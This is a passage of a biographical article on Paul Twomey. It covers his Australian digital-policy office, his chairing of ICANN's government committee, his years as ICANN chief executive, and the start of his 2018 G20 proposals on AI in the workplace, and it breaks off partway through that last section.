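# Paul Twomey: Australian digital policy, ICANN, and the governance of data and AI

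## Australian government work and the chair of ICANN's government committee, to 2002

Paul Twomey is an Australian former official and executive who has worked since the 1990s on the rules for digital technology. From 1997 to 2000 he ran the National Office for the Information Economy (NOIE), the Australian federal office for Internet and e-commerce policy. He was the first chair of the committee of governments that advises ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, and later ICANN's chief executive. More recently he has worked on data and artificial intelligence. ICANN's *Paul Twomey Biography* lists him as a member of the AI ethics advisory panel of the software company SAP and a co-chair of digitisation groups in Think20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of large economies. Governments and companies now disagree about who should write the rules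 for AI, and Twomey spent the years around 2000 in a similar dispute over the Internet's system of names and addresses.

### How the Internet's names came under ICANN

The Internet's domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numbers computers use to find one another. At the top of the system, a short file called the root lists the top-level domains, both general ones such as .com and two-letter country codes such as .au for Australia. The operator of each top-level domain keeps the list of names beneath it. Somebody has to coordinate the system, because a name is useful only if it leads to the same place from everywhere. If two organisations each ran their own version of .au, an e-mail could reach different people depending on where it was sent from.

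Until late 1998 the United States government, its contractors and volunteers did this work. The Clinton administration published a draft plan, the Green Paper, followed in June 1998 by a policy statement, the White Paper, which proposed handing the work to a new private body. ICANN, a California non-profit with an international board, was established that November. In ICANN's *President's Report* (2002), Stuart Lynn, its president from 2001, wrote that the founders expected a private body to start work sooner than a treaty organisation, react faster, and let in more of the people who ran and used the network. This arrangement is usually called multistakeholder governance. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments share in making the rules, whereas in a treaty organisation governments would decide. From the start, it was unsettled how much say governments should have.

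### From Queensland to the National Office for the Information Economy

Twomey took a first-class arts degree at the University of Queensland, a master's in political science and international relations at Pennsylvania State University, and a doctorate in international relations at Cambridge. His thesis dealt with the search for a stable economic and political order between 1919 and 1941, the period in which the League of Nations rose and failed. He said in an interview for APNIC's *A lifetime protecting the Internet protocol* (2020) that the subject had seemed irrelevant to his early jobs and became useful at ICANN. (APNIC is the Asia-Pacific registry for Internet addresses.)

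He worked for the consultancy McKinsey from 1989 to 1994 (ICANN, 2003) and advised on the deregulation of Australian telecommunications. He then joined Austrade, the Australian Trade Commission, first as head of strategy and later as head of its European operations. Early in 1997 he wrote a study there, *Austrade scenarios for the Australian trading environment*, which considered, among other things, how an East Asian economic collapse would affect Australian exports. A financial crisis struck the region later that year. ICANN's *Paul Twomey, Senior President* says the study influenced the government's response, but this is an employer's biography of its own former chief executive, and the claim should carry little weight without independent support.

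The Prime Minister established NOIE in 1997, and its main product was a national strategy for the information economy. Twomey told APNIC that the work involved consulting industry and the state and federal governments, using econometrics to estimate the value of Internet use, and looking for mistakes other countries had made. The office estimated that a successful strategy could add roughly the equivalent of Singapore's economy to Australia's. Twomey suspects that "a fair amount of it happened", but he gave no measurement.

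The programme's legal work included the Electronic Transactions Act 1999. Many laws required writing or a signature, and businesses could not be sure that an e-mail would satisfy them. Under the Act, a transaction governed by federal law is not invalid merely because it was made electronically, and people can meet requirements for writing, signatures and record-keeping electronically, subject to conditions.

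It is harder to say how much of this Twomey did himself. When he resigned in July 2000, the communications minister, Richard Alston, issued a statement, which Corliss (2000) circulated in full in *Twomey Resigns From NOIE, Stays On At GAC*. Alston listed the Act, a digital copyright law, a privacy bill for the private sector and the regulation of online content as the Government's achievements during Twomey's term. Ministers proposed those laws and Parliament considered them, while Twomey ran the office that coordinated much of the policy. Alston credited Twomey personally with advocacy and "personal diplomacy" in the international negotiations over Internet rules. Ministers' farewell statements tend to be generous, but ICANN's records support this part.

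Sources disagree on whether Twomey became chief executive in 1997 or 1998. Alston named him as founding chief executive of an office established in 1997, and ICANN also gives 1997 as the starting year. The 1998 date in some profiles may come from confusion with his second post, Special Adviser for Information Economy and Technology, which ICANN's history project dates from 1998 to 2000.

Twomey became involved in the debate over domain names through NOIE. Ira Magaziner, the Clinton adviser behind the American plan, spoke at an e-commerce summit in Canberra in April 1998, and the two men later worked closely together. Twomey told APNIC that Australia was the only country to send a formal public reply to the Green Paper. The reply supported the idea but asked for far more international and open participation, and he said much of the White Paper came from it. The White Paper did endorse international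 input. But several governments were negotiating with Washington over the same texts, according to a report that the ICANN Governmental Advisory Committee (2005) prepared for a United Nations working group, so Australia's influence on the change is hard to isolate.

### The Governmental Advisory Committee

ICANN's bylaws barred government officials from its board. Governments instead had a Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which could advise on ICANN activities that related to national laws or international agreements. On 3 February 1999, ICANN announced that its board had unanimously chosen Twomey to lead the committee. Michaelson (1999) forwarded the announcement to an Australian mailing list as *Twomey to Develop and Lead ICANN Governmental Advisory C'ttee*. One of Twomey's main tasks was to work out the committee's structure and mandate, which were not yet settled.

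The committee first met in Singapore on 2 March 1999, with 23 delegations, and endorsed the principles behind ICANN. Twomey told ICANN (1999) that the governments had backed the idea that "the Internet is best managed by the Internet community itself". Many in that community doubted that governments would limit themselves to giving advice. At the second meeting, in Berlin that May, the delegates met privately for most of the day before Twomey took questions in public. Nick Patience, a journalist covering the event, described the mood as suspicious and at times hostile. Many speakers thought the committee was a disguised form of government intervention. Twomey replied that ICANN's board was free to ignore its advice.

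The ICANN Governmental Advisory Committee's *Executive Minutes* (1999) record Twomey's defence of its closed meetings. He said that some of the countries represented had been at war with each other within the past twenty years, and that in open session their officials would make press statements instead of working. He added that the public could lobby their own representatives beforehand and read the communiqué afterwards. This is a fair account of how diplomats behave, but closing the meetings meant that outsiders could see what the governments had agreed without seeing how they reached agreement.

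The minutes also show that Twomey kept his roles separate. NOIE supplied the secretariat, but Erica Roberts represented Australia, so Twomey did not have to argue his own country's case while chairing. He was strict about who counted as a government. Norfolk Island, an Australian territory, could not attend, and Moldova's delegate had to leave for two agenda items because he came from the private company that ran the country's domain, .md. Before leaving, the delegate told the committee that .md earned money for Moldova and should stay open to buyers from anywhere.

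Both sides in these quarrels had defensible positions. Supporters of private leadership argued that the engineers and companies who ran the system understood it best, and that intergovernmental bodies were slow and tended to bargain over unrelated matters. Those who wanted a stronger public role answered that domain names affect competition, privacy and consumer protection, for which governments, unlike ICANN, a Californian corporation, are responsible to their populations. They could add that the private model already involved one government. ICANN only recommended changes to the root, and its recommendations went to the US Department of Commerce, as a paper published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, explained.

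### The country-code principles of 2000

The two positions first overlapped on country-code domains. In the Internet's early years, the people who ran the root had given many of these domains to whoever was technically able and willing to manage them. Robert Elz, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, had managed .au since 1986. The only general guidance was RFC 1591, a technical memorandum from the mid-1990s, which gave managers a duty to serve the local community and the global Internet community. It did not specify who represented the local community when people disagreed.

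The GAC's *Principles for Delegation and Administration of ccTLDs Presented by Governmental Advisory Committee* (2000) give the government "ultimate public policy authority" over its country's domain. The manager holds the domain in trust and acquires no property in it. The principles call for written understandings between the government and ICANN, between ICANN and the manager, and between the government and the manager, which could be laws, contracts or memoranda. If the government tells ICANN that the manager has broken their understanding or that its term has expired, ICANN should act "with the utmost promptness" to reassign the domain. Without such an understanding, the government must produce evidence, for instance that the manager lacks the support of both the local community and the government itself. ICANN remains responsible for technical matters. Managers must follow its policies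 on interoperability and contribute to its costs, and a government should cooperate if ICANN warns that a domain threatens the stability of the system.

Twomey sent the principles to ICANN's chairman, Esther Dyson, on 23 February 2000. In his covering letter, *Letter from GAC Chairman Paul Twomey Transmitting GAC Views* (Twomey, 2000), he repeated that ultimate policy authority over country codes rests with governments and public authorities. Within two weeks, a group that included managers of country-code domains was circulating a rival text, ICANN's *Alternate ccTLD Best Practices Draft* (2000), which took RFC 1591 as its starting point. The managers' side had good reason to object, because a government and its country's Internet users have different interests, and a rule that lets the government remove a manager makes it easier to put pressure on a well-run domain. The GAC's text rules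 out arbitrary treatment of managers and requires that registered names keep working during a handover, at least long enough for their holders to move, but it names no independent body to judge whether a government has acted arbitrarily.

The principles were formally only advice, but ICANN used them, together with RFC 1591 and its own policy document, as a basis for handling requests to reassign domains. The ICANN Governmental Advisory Committee reported in 2005 that some governments had also used them as a guide for national legislation. Twomey had given an assurance in Berlin that the board could ignore the committee, which was correct under ICANN's bylaws but underestimated the committee's influence. His two positions in those years are consistent if national domains are considered separately from the shared technical core. He wanted governments to have final authority over the domains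 but only to advise on the core. Australia was moving the same way at home. An industry body, auDA, took over .au with the government's endorsement and signed ICANN's first formal agreement with a country-code operator in 2001.

### Representing Australia after NOIE

When Twomey left NOIE on 24 July 2000 to return to the private sector, Alston appointed him Australia's part-time Special Representative for ICANN and the domain name system. The post gave him the official position that the GAC required of each member's accredited representative, and he stayed on as the committee's chair. NOIE continued to provide the secretariat. For two years from October 2000, he chaired the committee while also running his own Internet consultancy, Argo P@cific.

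The committee re-elected him in March 2001. InternetNews' *ICANN* (2001) reported that he planned to use his second term to bring in governments that had not yet grasped what the domain name system meant for them. The committee grew from 49 members in 1999 to 73 in 2002, and the number of African members rose from two to seven.

### Government seats on the board

The second test of the governments' role came from within ICANN on 24 February 2002, when Lynn told the community that the purely private model had failed. Most operators of the root servers and most of the 243 country-code registries had signed no agreement with ICANN, which was short of money and staff and had no power to compel anyone. Lynn still thought a treaty organisation would be worse. He proposed a public-private partnership with a board of 15 trustees, five of them nominated by governments and confirmed by the board.

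Some opposed the plan because it would have removed the seats meant for representatives of ordinary Internet users. Lynn defended this by saying that ICANN had no mandate to invent institutions of global democracy. Others thought the plan betrayed ICANN's founding idea. One critic wrote, in a comment carried in InternetNews' *ICANN Chief Calls For Overhaul*, that ICANN was supposed to save the Internet from governments and now "turns to governments to save it from the Internet".

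Governments were cautious about the offer. When the GAC met the board in Accra, Ghana, on 12 March, France asked how the five trustees would relate to the governments that had named them. Lynn said he had left that vague on purpose, and that he had people from outside government in mind. Spain's delegate pointed out that an American organisation still ran the system. Twomey asked for careful language, a list of what ICANN was and was not responsible for, and more time. These details come from the Chaos Computer Club's *Notes from the GAC to board meeting* (2002), typed during the session by a note-taker who labelled both Lynn's and Twomey's remarks "propaganda", so they are only a guide to the general drift of the discussion. They are consistent with the next day's official text, the ICANN Governmental Advisory Committee's *Communiqué of the Governmental Advisory Committee* (2002), in which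 the committee welcomed the idea of partnership and called it premature to comment on structure.

The committee held two extra meetings, in Brussels and Canberra, before giving its formal answer in Bucharest on 26 June. By then the question was largely settled. On 31 May the board members in charge of the reform had rejected government-nominated seats, as ADLAW By Request's *ICANN Committee Refines Governance Reform Proposal* (2002) reported. Their final Blueprint of 20 June gave the GAC's chair a non-voting seat on the board. The GAC was therefore not responsible for the formal defeat of Lynn's scheme, although its coolness in March may have contributed.

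In the ICANN Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC)'s *Governmental Advisory Committee Statement on ICANN Reform* (2002), governments said that public officials other than the GAC's chair should stay off the board because of "the risks of politicization". This wording does not strictly cover the private citizens Lynn had in mind. The governments declined for a similar reason to pay directly into ICANN's budget. In return, they asked for more influence as advisers. They wanted the right to raise matters with the board unprompted, an explanation of how it had used their advice, and an attempt to reach agreement whenever it intended to go against that advice. If the attempt failed, the board would decide, and governments would remain free to act under their own laws.

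Several members thought this did not go far enough or was the wrong approach. France, Germany, Spain and Switzerland opposed giving the committee's chair even a non-voting seat on the board, arguing that he would have to deal with business of no public interest and would compromise the committee's independence. An annex with alternative wording, which Germany, France and Spain each cited on particular points, called for compulsory consultation before any decision with public policy implications and left open the possibility that governments would one day take part "on a different legal basis". The ITU dissociated itself from portions of the statement. The United States saw no need to strengthen the Blueprint's language about public authorities. The statement gives the majority position with the dissents attached, and does not record Twomey's own preference.

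ICANN's board adopted the Blueprint on 28 June (ICANN, *Evolution and Reform*, 2002). A week later, in *Letter from M. Stuart Lynn to Dr. Paul Twomey* (2002), Lynn welcomed the majority's support for the non-voting liaison and said the proposed consultation procedure was compatible with ICANN's plans. The GAC submitted detailed amendments to the bylaws in Shanghai in October, and the revised bylaws gave it the right to put issues directly to the board.

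Twomey's chairmanship ended the following month. It lasted three years and nine months, counting from the announcement in February 1999 to the end date ICANN gives, November 2002. Sources differ on the term, giving 1998–2003, 1999–2002 or "three years". The European Commission took over the secretariat from NOIE. In March 2003 ICANN's board appointed Twomey to succeed Lynn as chief executive.

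## Running ICANN, 2003 to 2009

Twomey took over from Stuart Lynn on 27 March 2003, as ICANN (2003) had announced the week before, and became the first non-American to run the organisation. According to InternetNews' *First Non-American to Head ICANN*, he pledged that his consultancy, Argo P@cific, would do no business with ICANN while he was there.

ICANN was still small when Twomey arrived. According to its *2009 Annual Report* (2009), it had one office and 23 staff from four countries then, and four offices and 108 staff from 21 countries when he left. Its approved budget for the year to June 2003 was $6.0 million, according to its *Fiscal Year 2003–2004 Budget* (2003). For the year that began as he stepped down, ICANN's finance chief, Wilson (2009), put operating expenses at $54.4 million and revenue at $63.6 million in *FY10 Operating Plan and Budget*.

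### What the chief executive could decide

The chief executive ran the staff, prepared the budget and negotiated contracts. The job came with a seat on the board, but the board had hired him and had the final vote on budgets, major contracts and new top-level domains. He needed its approval even to spend the $300,000 that the 2003–04 budget set aside for unforeseen projects. Policy on names was supposed to come from councils of interested groups, including the registries, which run top-level domains, and the registrars, which sell names to the public. In 2006 an audience of domain-name investors asked Twomey why ICANN was adding top-level domains at all. According to a paraphrase by Domain Name Wire (2006), he answered that this was not his decision.

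Registrars had leverage over Twomey because their fees funded most of ICANN's budget. ICANN could charge them directly only if registrars responsible for two-thirds of the fees approved the budget. In 2004 he proposed to spend $15.8 million, nearly twice the previous year's figure, with $11.4 million to come from registrars. Smaller registrars withheld approval, saying that fees this high would harm competition. InternetNews reported that the plan got the votes it needed only some time after the board had adopted it.

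Critics accused Twomey of building an empire. He told McCarthy (2005), in *ICANN prez delivers internet vision*, that people came to ICANN's meetings, demanded new programmes and left him with "another two million dollars worth of costs". The 2003–04 budget partly supports his account, since about $1.5 million of that year's $2.3 million increase paid for the 2002 reforms. But ICANN was under little pressure to economise, because its income came from companies that could not go to another supplier.

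Twomey also had more influence than his formal powers suggest, because his staff drafted the contracts. McCarthy reported that when ICANN put .net out to tender in 2005, the staff made large changes to the terms that hardly anyone noticed during the comment period. The existing operator, VeriSign, won. The reaction was so angry that the board's chairman, Vint Cerf, apologised at a public meeting for ICANN's handling of the process. Twomey insisted that nobody had favoured any bidder and that most of the complaints were about the result, but he accepted that ICANN needed better ways to involve people in its consultations.

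### Site Finder and the .com contract

VeriSign, an American company that ran .com and .net, tested ICANN's authority within six months of Twomey's arrival. Until September 2003, anyone who typed an unregistered .com name got an error message. VeriSign then changed its servers to return the address of its own search page, Site Finder, which carried paid links. The change also affected software other than web browsers, such as spam filters that checked whether the sender's domain existed, because every possible .com name now appeared to exist.

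VeriSign argued that Site Finder helped people who had mistyped an address, and that its contract did not forbid the service. It also argued that if ICANN could veto a new product whenever engineers disliked it, ICANN was acting as a regulator without legal authority. VeriSign's opponents answered that the company held .com on behalf of everyone who used it, and had changed a shared system overnight, for profit, without asking anybody. ICANN sent an ultimatum in early October, and VeriSign suspended the service on 4 October.

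In February 2004 VeriSign sued, claiming that ICANN had exceeded its authority. A court dismissed the antitrust part of the case that August, and the two sides announced a settlement in October 2005. ICANN's board approved it on 28 February 2006, together with a new .com contract. VeriSign accepted a procedure for reviewing new services like Site Finder. In return it could raise its $6 wholesale price by up to 7% in four of the contract's six years, and it had a strong expectation of renewal.

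Registrars and several members of Congress attacked the deal. They wanted competitive bidding or a firm limit on price, because owners of .com names cannot easily move. A business that changes its address loses its visitors and its e-mail. Twomey defended the deal by saying, again in Domain Name Wire's paraphrase, that the $6 fee had been arbitrary in the first place. This does not answer the objection, because an arbitrary price could as easily have been too high as too low, and without a tender nobody could tell which.

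ICANN also gained financially from the company it was supposed to supervise. Under the contract, VeriSign paid a fixed annual fee. Domain Name Wire reported that the fee would rise from $12 million to $18 million in 2009–10, more than a quarter of ICANN's expected revenue. The settlement ended an expensive lawsuit and established that a registry needed ICANN's consent for a service like Site Finder, but the owners of .com names bore much of the cost.

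### The United Nations summit

Governments posed a larger threat to ICANN than VeriSign did. The United Nations held its World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Several developing countries wanted to put the Internet under the UN or its member states. Their economies were coming to depend on a system that a Californian corporation ran under contract to a single foreign government. They could advise ICANN through the GAC, but in a UN body they would have had a vote equal to that of the United States.

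The existing system also favoured the Internet's early users. In *UN takeover of Internet?*, an American academic told Schenker (2003) that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had more Internet addresses than all of China. People who wrote in Chinese or Arabic still had to end their web addresses in Latin letters.

The Washington Times (2003) reported that the United States, backed by the European Union, Japan and Canada, defeated the proposal in talks just before the Geneva meeting. But the delegates agreed that a UN group should study the question. On 5 December, during those talks, they closed the room to observers, and guards escorted out Twomey, who had flown for 20 hours to attend. He told Schenker by mobile phone that anyone could go to ICANN's meetings, while here diplomats were "deciding in a closed forum how 750 million people should reach the Internet". His contrast held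 for ICANN's public sessions but less well for the GAC, whose closed meetings he had defended in 1999 on grounds that the Geneva delegates could also have used.

Some proposals were modest. Talal Abu-Ghazaleh, a Jordanian businessman and vice-chairman of a UN technology task force, wanted an oversight committee for ICANN with the United States as its permanent president. International bodies would have had permanent seats, and each continent would have elected a member. ICANN would have stayed in America, under American law, with the same technical staff. Twomey saw no need for this because nearly 100 governments already belonged to ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee.

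Twomey's main argument was that governments were confusing separate problems. In Technology Review's *Domain Master* (2004), he divided Internet governance into four layers: technical coordination, law, economic development, and social and cultural questions. He said ICANN worked only on the first. In his view, governments were welcome to negotiate about spam or child pornography, but a body in which they alone made the decisions could "fracture, weaken, and politicize" the technical work. This argument is persuasive for the protocols that let machines find one another, but less persuasive for much of what ICANN did. Decisions about the price of a .com name or which new domains should exist benefit some people at the expense of others, whatever layer they belong to.

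In March 2004 Twomey had half an hour in New York to explain this to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. He told APNIC that he brought three maps. One showed the political borders that foreign ministries worked with, another showed the cables that telephone companies and the ITU cared about, and the last showed the networks that make up the Internet, with no borders. He told Annan that their shared challenge was to make this last map work with the map of states. By Twomey's account, Annan was afterwards determined that the Internet would not break "on his watch", and repeatedly said that the summit should not look like a UN takeover. Twomey's recollection is the only source that connects the maps with Annan's position. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) reported that in Tunis Annan thanked the United States for developing the Internet but also asked for "more international participation".

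Annan appointed the study group, the Working Group on Internet Governance, which reported in July 2005. It set out four models, only one of which left ICANN autonomous, and stated that no single government should have a pre-eminent role. Twomey told McCarthy that anyone who expected a treaty to bind every country and every Internet company was living in "political fantasy land". He said that the Internet consisted of more than 200,000 private networks and that national laws would stop at national borders. ICANN held the networks together, he said, through some 500 contracts, each requiring the other party to follow policies that ICANN's participants had agreed by consensus.

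A treaty could have been less ambitious. Under a framework convention, states agree on general principles first and settle the details later. Andjelkovic (2006), in *Internet Governance*, a master's dissertation in law, judged this the only traditional legal instrument that could make Internet governance accountable and legitimate, but found significant shortcomings in it. Twomey was probably right that no treaty was within reach in 2005. But his contracts were a way to bind companies, and the governments were asking who had the right to bind them.

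In September 2005 the European Union dropped its support for the American position and joined Iran, China and others in opposing ICANN's predominant role. Michael Gallagher, the senior American official on the subject, replied that the system was working "spectacularly", and Twomey called fears of American influence overstated, as Newswatch's *EU Tries to Unblock Internet Impasse* (2005) reported. ICANN's defenders could point out that Americans held only three of its fifteen board seats and that its chief executive was Australian, as The New Atlantis' *The U.N.'s Net Gambit* noted, but the American government still held its contract. In October, when asked to choose between the American and European positions, Twomey said that ICANN had "to get along with all governments", according to The Register's *ICANN prez welcomes new era of internet* (2005).

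The summit ended in a compromise, the Tunis Agenda of 18 November 2005. ICANN kept its functions, and the United States kept its authority over the root. Governments agreed that no country should interfere with another's country-code domain, and that all of them should have an equal role in international Internet policy. They asked for "enhanced cooperation" to bring this about but did not define it. They also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that is open to anyone and has no power to make binding decisions. Twomey's campaign had helped ICANN's case, but it probably mattered more that nobody could take the root away from the United States without its consent.

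### The .xxx domain and the opening of new domains

After Tunis, ICANN's claim to independence depended on how its board handled government objections to a particular decision. The company ICM Registry had applied in 2004 to run .xxx, a voluntary domain for pornography, as a "sponsored" domain. Sponsored domains had to serve a defined community with an organisation to represent it. On 1 June 2005 the board authorised Twomey's staff to negotiate a contract.

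That August, Gallagher wrote to ICANN that his department had received almost 6,000 letters and e-mails opposing the domain, and the GAC's chair asked the board for more time. In March 2006, Cerf and Twomey took questions on .xxx at a press conference covered in Scoop's *Audio and Images*. By then, several governments were firmly against the domain. The board rejected the application on 30 March 2007 by nine votes to five, with Twomey abstaining.

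The board majority had reasons to reject .xxx apart from political pressure. Many pornography companies opposed the domain, which made it doubtful that it had a community behind it. The contract might also have required ICANN to check whether the operator enforced content rules, and Twomey had spent two years telling governments that ICANN had nothing to do with content. ICM and its supporters pointed out that the board had already started contract talks when governments complained, and only then found that the application did not qualify.

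Weeks before Gallagher's letter, Twomey had told McCarthy that he knew of no case in which the GAC "has not got what it’s asked for". He meant to reassure governments that they did not need the UN, but the remark fits poorly with his 1999 assurance that the board was free to ignore them.

ICM brought the first case under ICANN's independent review procedure. In February 2010 a panel of three arbitrators ruled two to one in its favour. The majority held that the board had accepted in June 2005 that .xxx met the sponsorship criteria, and that its later change of mind was not consistent with neutral, objective and fair application of documented policy. The panel could reach this conclusion without proving that governments had dictated the result. It also held that its findings were advisory, so the board could disregard them. The board approved .xxx in March 2011.

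By then ICANN had decided to stop choosing new top-level domains in small batches. The board adopted a policy in Paris on 26 June 2008 under which any organisation could apply for almost any ending if it met published criteria. In principle, clear rules would leave less room for another dispute like the one over .xxx. Trademark owners feared that they would have to buy their own names again under hundreds of endings. Even investors in domain names were unsure, and only 45% of respondents to Domain Name Wire's 2006 survey wanted more top-level domains. Writing the rules took another three years, and ICANN accepted the first applications in January 2012.

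In 2004 Twomey called domains in non-Latin scripts ICANN's most important challenge. He compared English on the Internet to Latin in medieval Christendom, a common language about to give way to many. In 2009 he predicted that the first of these domains would arrive in early 2010. ICANN opened a fast track for country names in scripts such as Arabic and Chinese in November 2009, and the first entered the root in May 2010.

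### Oversight by the United States

ICANN's agreement with the US Department of Commerce, signed in 1998, was supposed to last two years. The department kept extending it, and in 2003 Twomey negotiated a new version that ran to September 2006. He said several times that he expected American control to end when it expired. But on 30 June 2005 the US government said it would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root. Twomey told McCarthy that the statement was probably aimed at other governments before the Tunis summit, and pointed out that it did not mention ICANN's agreement. This was too optimistic, as the department repeated in July 2008, long after the summit, that it had no plans to hand over the root.

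On 20 September 2006, Twomey described ICANN to a Senate subcommittee as a private-sector organisation with a global task (Twomey, 2006, *Testimony of Dr. Paul Twomey*). Nine days later he signed the Joint Project Agreement with the Commerce Department. The agreement ran for three years and required ICANN to report annually on its progress.

By 2009 Twomey wanted ICANN's agreement with the US Commerce Department to lapse. He told The Chronicle that ICANN was ready to stand on its own (*World will change ICANN's future, CEO says*). The agreement also gave other governments a lasting reason to complain, because it let one government review the work of a body that served them all. Supporters of the agreement asked who else could hold ICANN to account. The board could overrule the Governmental Advisory Committee and disregard the independent review panel, and owners of .com names had no vote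 on the price. The Commerce Department did have power over ICANN. It had to approve the 2006 .com contract, and before doing so it added a right to review any renewal. American oversight was hard to justify to other countries, but it was the only strong outside check on ICANN.

The agreement expired on 30 September 2009, and the Affirmation of Commitments replaced it. Twomey had already stepped down, and his successor, Rod Beckstrom, signed for ICANN. The Affirmation had no expiry date. It replaced reports to Washington with regular reviews of subjects such as accountability and security, carried out by teams drawn from governments and ICANN's other participants. Beckstrom wrote in the annual report that ICANN was now "globally accountable".

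This went too far, because the Affirmation left the government's other powers in place. ICANN still managed the root's records under a separate contract with the US government, and the Commerce Department still authorised each change. That contract ended on 1 October 2016, seven years after Twomey said ICANN was ready.

### Leaving ICANN

Twomey announced in Mexico City on 2 March 2009 that he would leave ICANN. According to ICANN (2009), he had told the board the year before that he did not want another three-year contract. The NZ Herald reported that one reason he gave was a fear of becoming "Mr. ICANN". CircleID (2009) mentioned reports that he was the leading candidate to run Australia's new national broadband network, but the job went to someone else.

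Twomey's last full day as chief executive was 30 June 2009. The board's resolution (ICANN, 2009) set the handover for noon California time on 1 July. He then spent six months as Senior President, a post the board created so he could help Beckstrom settle in. This probably explains why some profiles, including Global Solutions Initiative's *Paul Twomey*, describe him as running ICANN until 2010.

The same profile and a biography from The New Institute state that the *New York Times* described Twomey as "the Chief Operating Officer of the Internet". Neither gives a date or an article, so the phrase is best credited to the biographies. It also suggests more control than he had. He told McCarthy that the Internet was a collection of private networks and that "nobody owns the whole thing".

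## Consulting, CIGI and rules for AI at work

After ICANN, Twomey returned to Argo P@cific, the consultancy he had launched in October 2000, three months after leaving NOIE. Ira Magaziner, the Clinton adviser behind the American plan for ICANN, joined him as a partner at the launch (Aldred, *Twomey Builds On NOIE Foundation*, 2000). It is unclear how long Magaziner stayed. The firm offered advice and investment to companies building Internet businesses. According to Computerworld's *Online election changes dynamics at AIIA*, Twomey's pitch was that many Australian technology companies were undervalued and suffered from a perceived lack of links abroad.

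Twomey had pledged that Argo would do no business with ICANN, yet ICANN obtained his own services through the firm. ICANN's *Approval of Check Signing Authorization and Expense Reimbursement* (2003) allowed payments of up to $22,366 a month under a consulting agreement with Argo. *Why Did ICANN Compensate Dr. Twomey’s Company for His Recruitment?* (2004), by the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, a critic of ICANN, faults ICANN for announcing his appointment without mentioning the agreement and for later approving up to $20,000 for Argo's expenses in recruiting him. It also notes that Twomey abstained from the board's votes on these payments. None of this shows that Argo sold ICANN anything else, but ICANN could have avoided the suspicion by disclosing the contract at the start.

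Argo P@cific now offers to advise governments, large companies and start-ups on strategy, cybersecurity, Internet governance and privacy, and to develop public policy. It also runs an incubator for new businesses. Companies that Twomey co-founded include Voy Robotics, STASH, which sells secure digital storage, and Leagle, of which he has been president. According to Global Solutions Initiative, he also co-founded Biosecurity Systems, which sells technology and services to reduce infections such as COVID-19 in public buildings and at sporting events. He co-owns several cybersecurity patents.

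Twomey writes on policy for some of the markets in which he does business. Rules that make companies protect personal data would tend to increase demand for Argo's advice and STASH's storage. The title page of his 2018 brief on AI at work names his think tank but not his companies. There is no evidence that the companies shaped the brief's proposals, and several proposals, such as a worker's right to appeal, would bring him no obvious business. Still, readers could have better judged whether his business interests affected the proposals if the brief had listed them.

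### Security as public health

In 2011 Twomey gave a talk on cybersecurity, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Governance and Instability*. He argued that international rules usually begin with a community of experts who agree on values, turn them into norms, and only then create an institution. His examples included the economists behind the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He doubted that the great powers would soon agree on a cyberwarfare treaty. He thought binding rules might come faster inside companies, because a company, unlike a state, controls its own network from the cables to the applications. He also suggested bringing companies and technical experts into the exchange of information about cybercrime, joking that he "would say this" after 20 years with multistakeholder organisations.

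The CyberGreen Institute, a non-profit founded by Yurie Ito, who had worked at ICANN and Japan's computer emergency response centre, follows a similar approach. Twomey was a senior adviser and later chaired the board. CyberGreen collects data on vulnerable and compromised machines so that governments and network operators can see whether their countries' networks are getting safer. In *Why I said “Yes” to CyberGreen*, Twomey compared this to draining the swamps where malaria spreads rather than developing drugs against it. CyberGreen has since worked on a framework for national scorecards. Publishing such measurements puts pressure on operators without a treaty, but cannot force them to repair machines.

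### CIGI and the Global Commission

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) is a think tank in Waterloo, Canada. Twomey gave it as his affiliation in 2018, and Boston Global Forum's *POLICY LAB* (2021) described him as a distinguished fellow, a post he probably already held in 2018. The Global Solutions Initiative's profile still lists the fellowship next to an event in April 2026, but ICANN's more recent biography omits it, so it is unclear whether he is still a fellow.

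CIGI and the British institute Chatham House launched the Global Commission on Internet Governance in January 2014, in response to fears that the Internet was fragmenting. Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, chaired the commission, and Twomey was one of its 29 members. CIGI's launch announcement (2014) included a statement that Internet governance was "too important to be left just to governments", which was close to Twomey's argument at the UN summit.

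The Global Commission on Internet Governance's *One Internet* (2016) called for a "social compact" in which states would protect their citizens under clear laws with safeguards against abuse, and businesses would assure customers that nobody would misuse their data. The report warned of a worst-case scenario in which crime, surveillance and worry about the "secretive ways that algorithms are used to collect data on their preferences" drive people off the Internet. Twomey later cited the report as having partly explored how outsiders could check an algorithm without seeing its code.

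Twomey's seat on SAP's AI ethics advisory panel brought him closer to workplace issues, because SAP sells software that employers use to manage their staff. The company therefore has a commercial interest in any rules for AI at work.

### The 2018 framework

In 2018 Twomey proposed principles for AI at work to the G20 governments in the brief *Building on the Hamburg Statement and The G20 Roadmap For Digitalization*. Think20 published it for Argentina's G20 presidency, and CIGI issued a version as *Toward a G20 framework for artificial intelligence in the workplace* (2018). By AI, Twomey meant automated decisions that rely on complex algorithms and machine learning. Most of his examples concern software that helps employers hire, assess, promote or dismiss people.

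He wrote during the scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, which he took as proof that governments had fallen behind companies driven only by the market. He wanted governments to act earlier on AI. In 2011 he had looked to companies for the quickest progress on cybersecurity, but now he asked governments to set the principles that companies should follow.

The brief also reflects that period's anxiety about jobs. It cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation within about 20 years. It gives more weight to a 2017 McKinsey Global Institute forecast that automation would displace between almost none and a third of work activities by 2030, with a midpoint of 15%, and that 75 million to 375 million people would have to change occupation. These ranges were a reason to plan for disruption, but they were too wide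 to give much idea of its size.

A footnote repeats a less careful forecast by the accounting firm KPMG that digital technologies could replace 130 million knowledge workers, "or 47 per cent of total US employment", by 2025. The two figures are inconsistent, because 130 million was most of the American workforce at the time. Losses on that scale also did not occur by 2025. Twomey's case for rules does not depend on these numbers, because an unfair hiring system harms applicants whether or not total employment falls.

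#### Data about workers

Under the framework, employers would tell workers, contractors and applicants what data they collect about them, why and from what sources. People could check the data and have it corrected, blocked or erased if it was wrong or breached their privacy rights. Employers would collect only what a stated purpose required and make it anonymous where possible. Only the employee and the relevant manager would see data that identifies a person.

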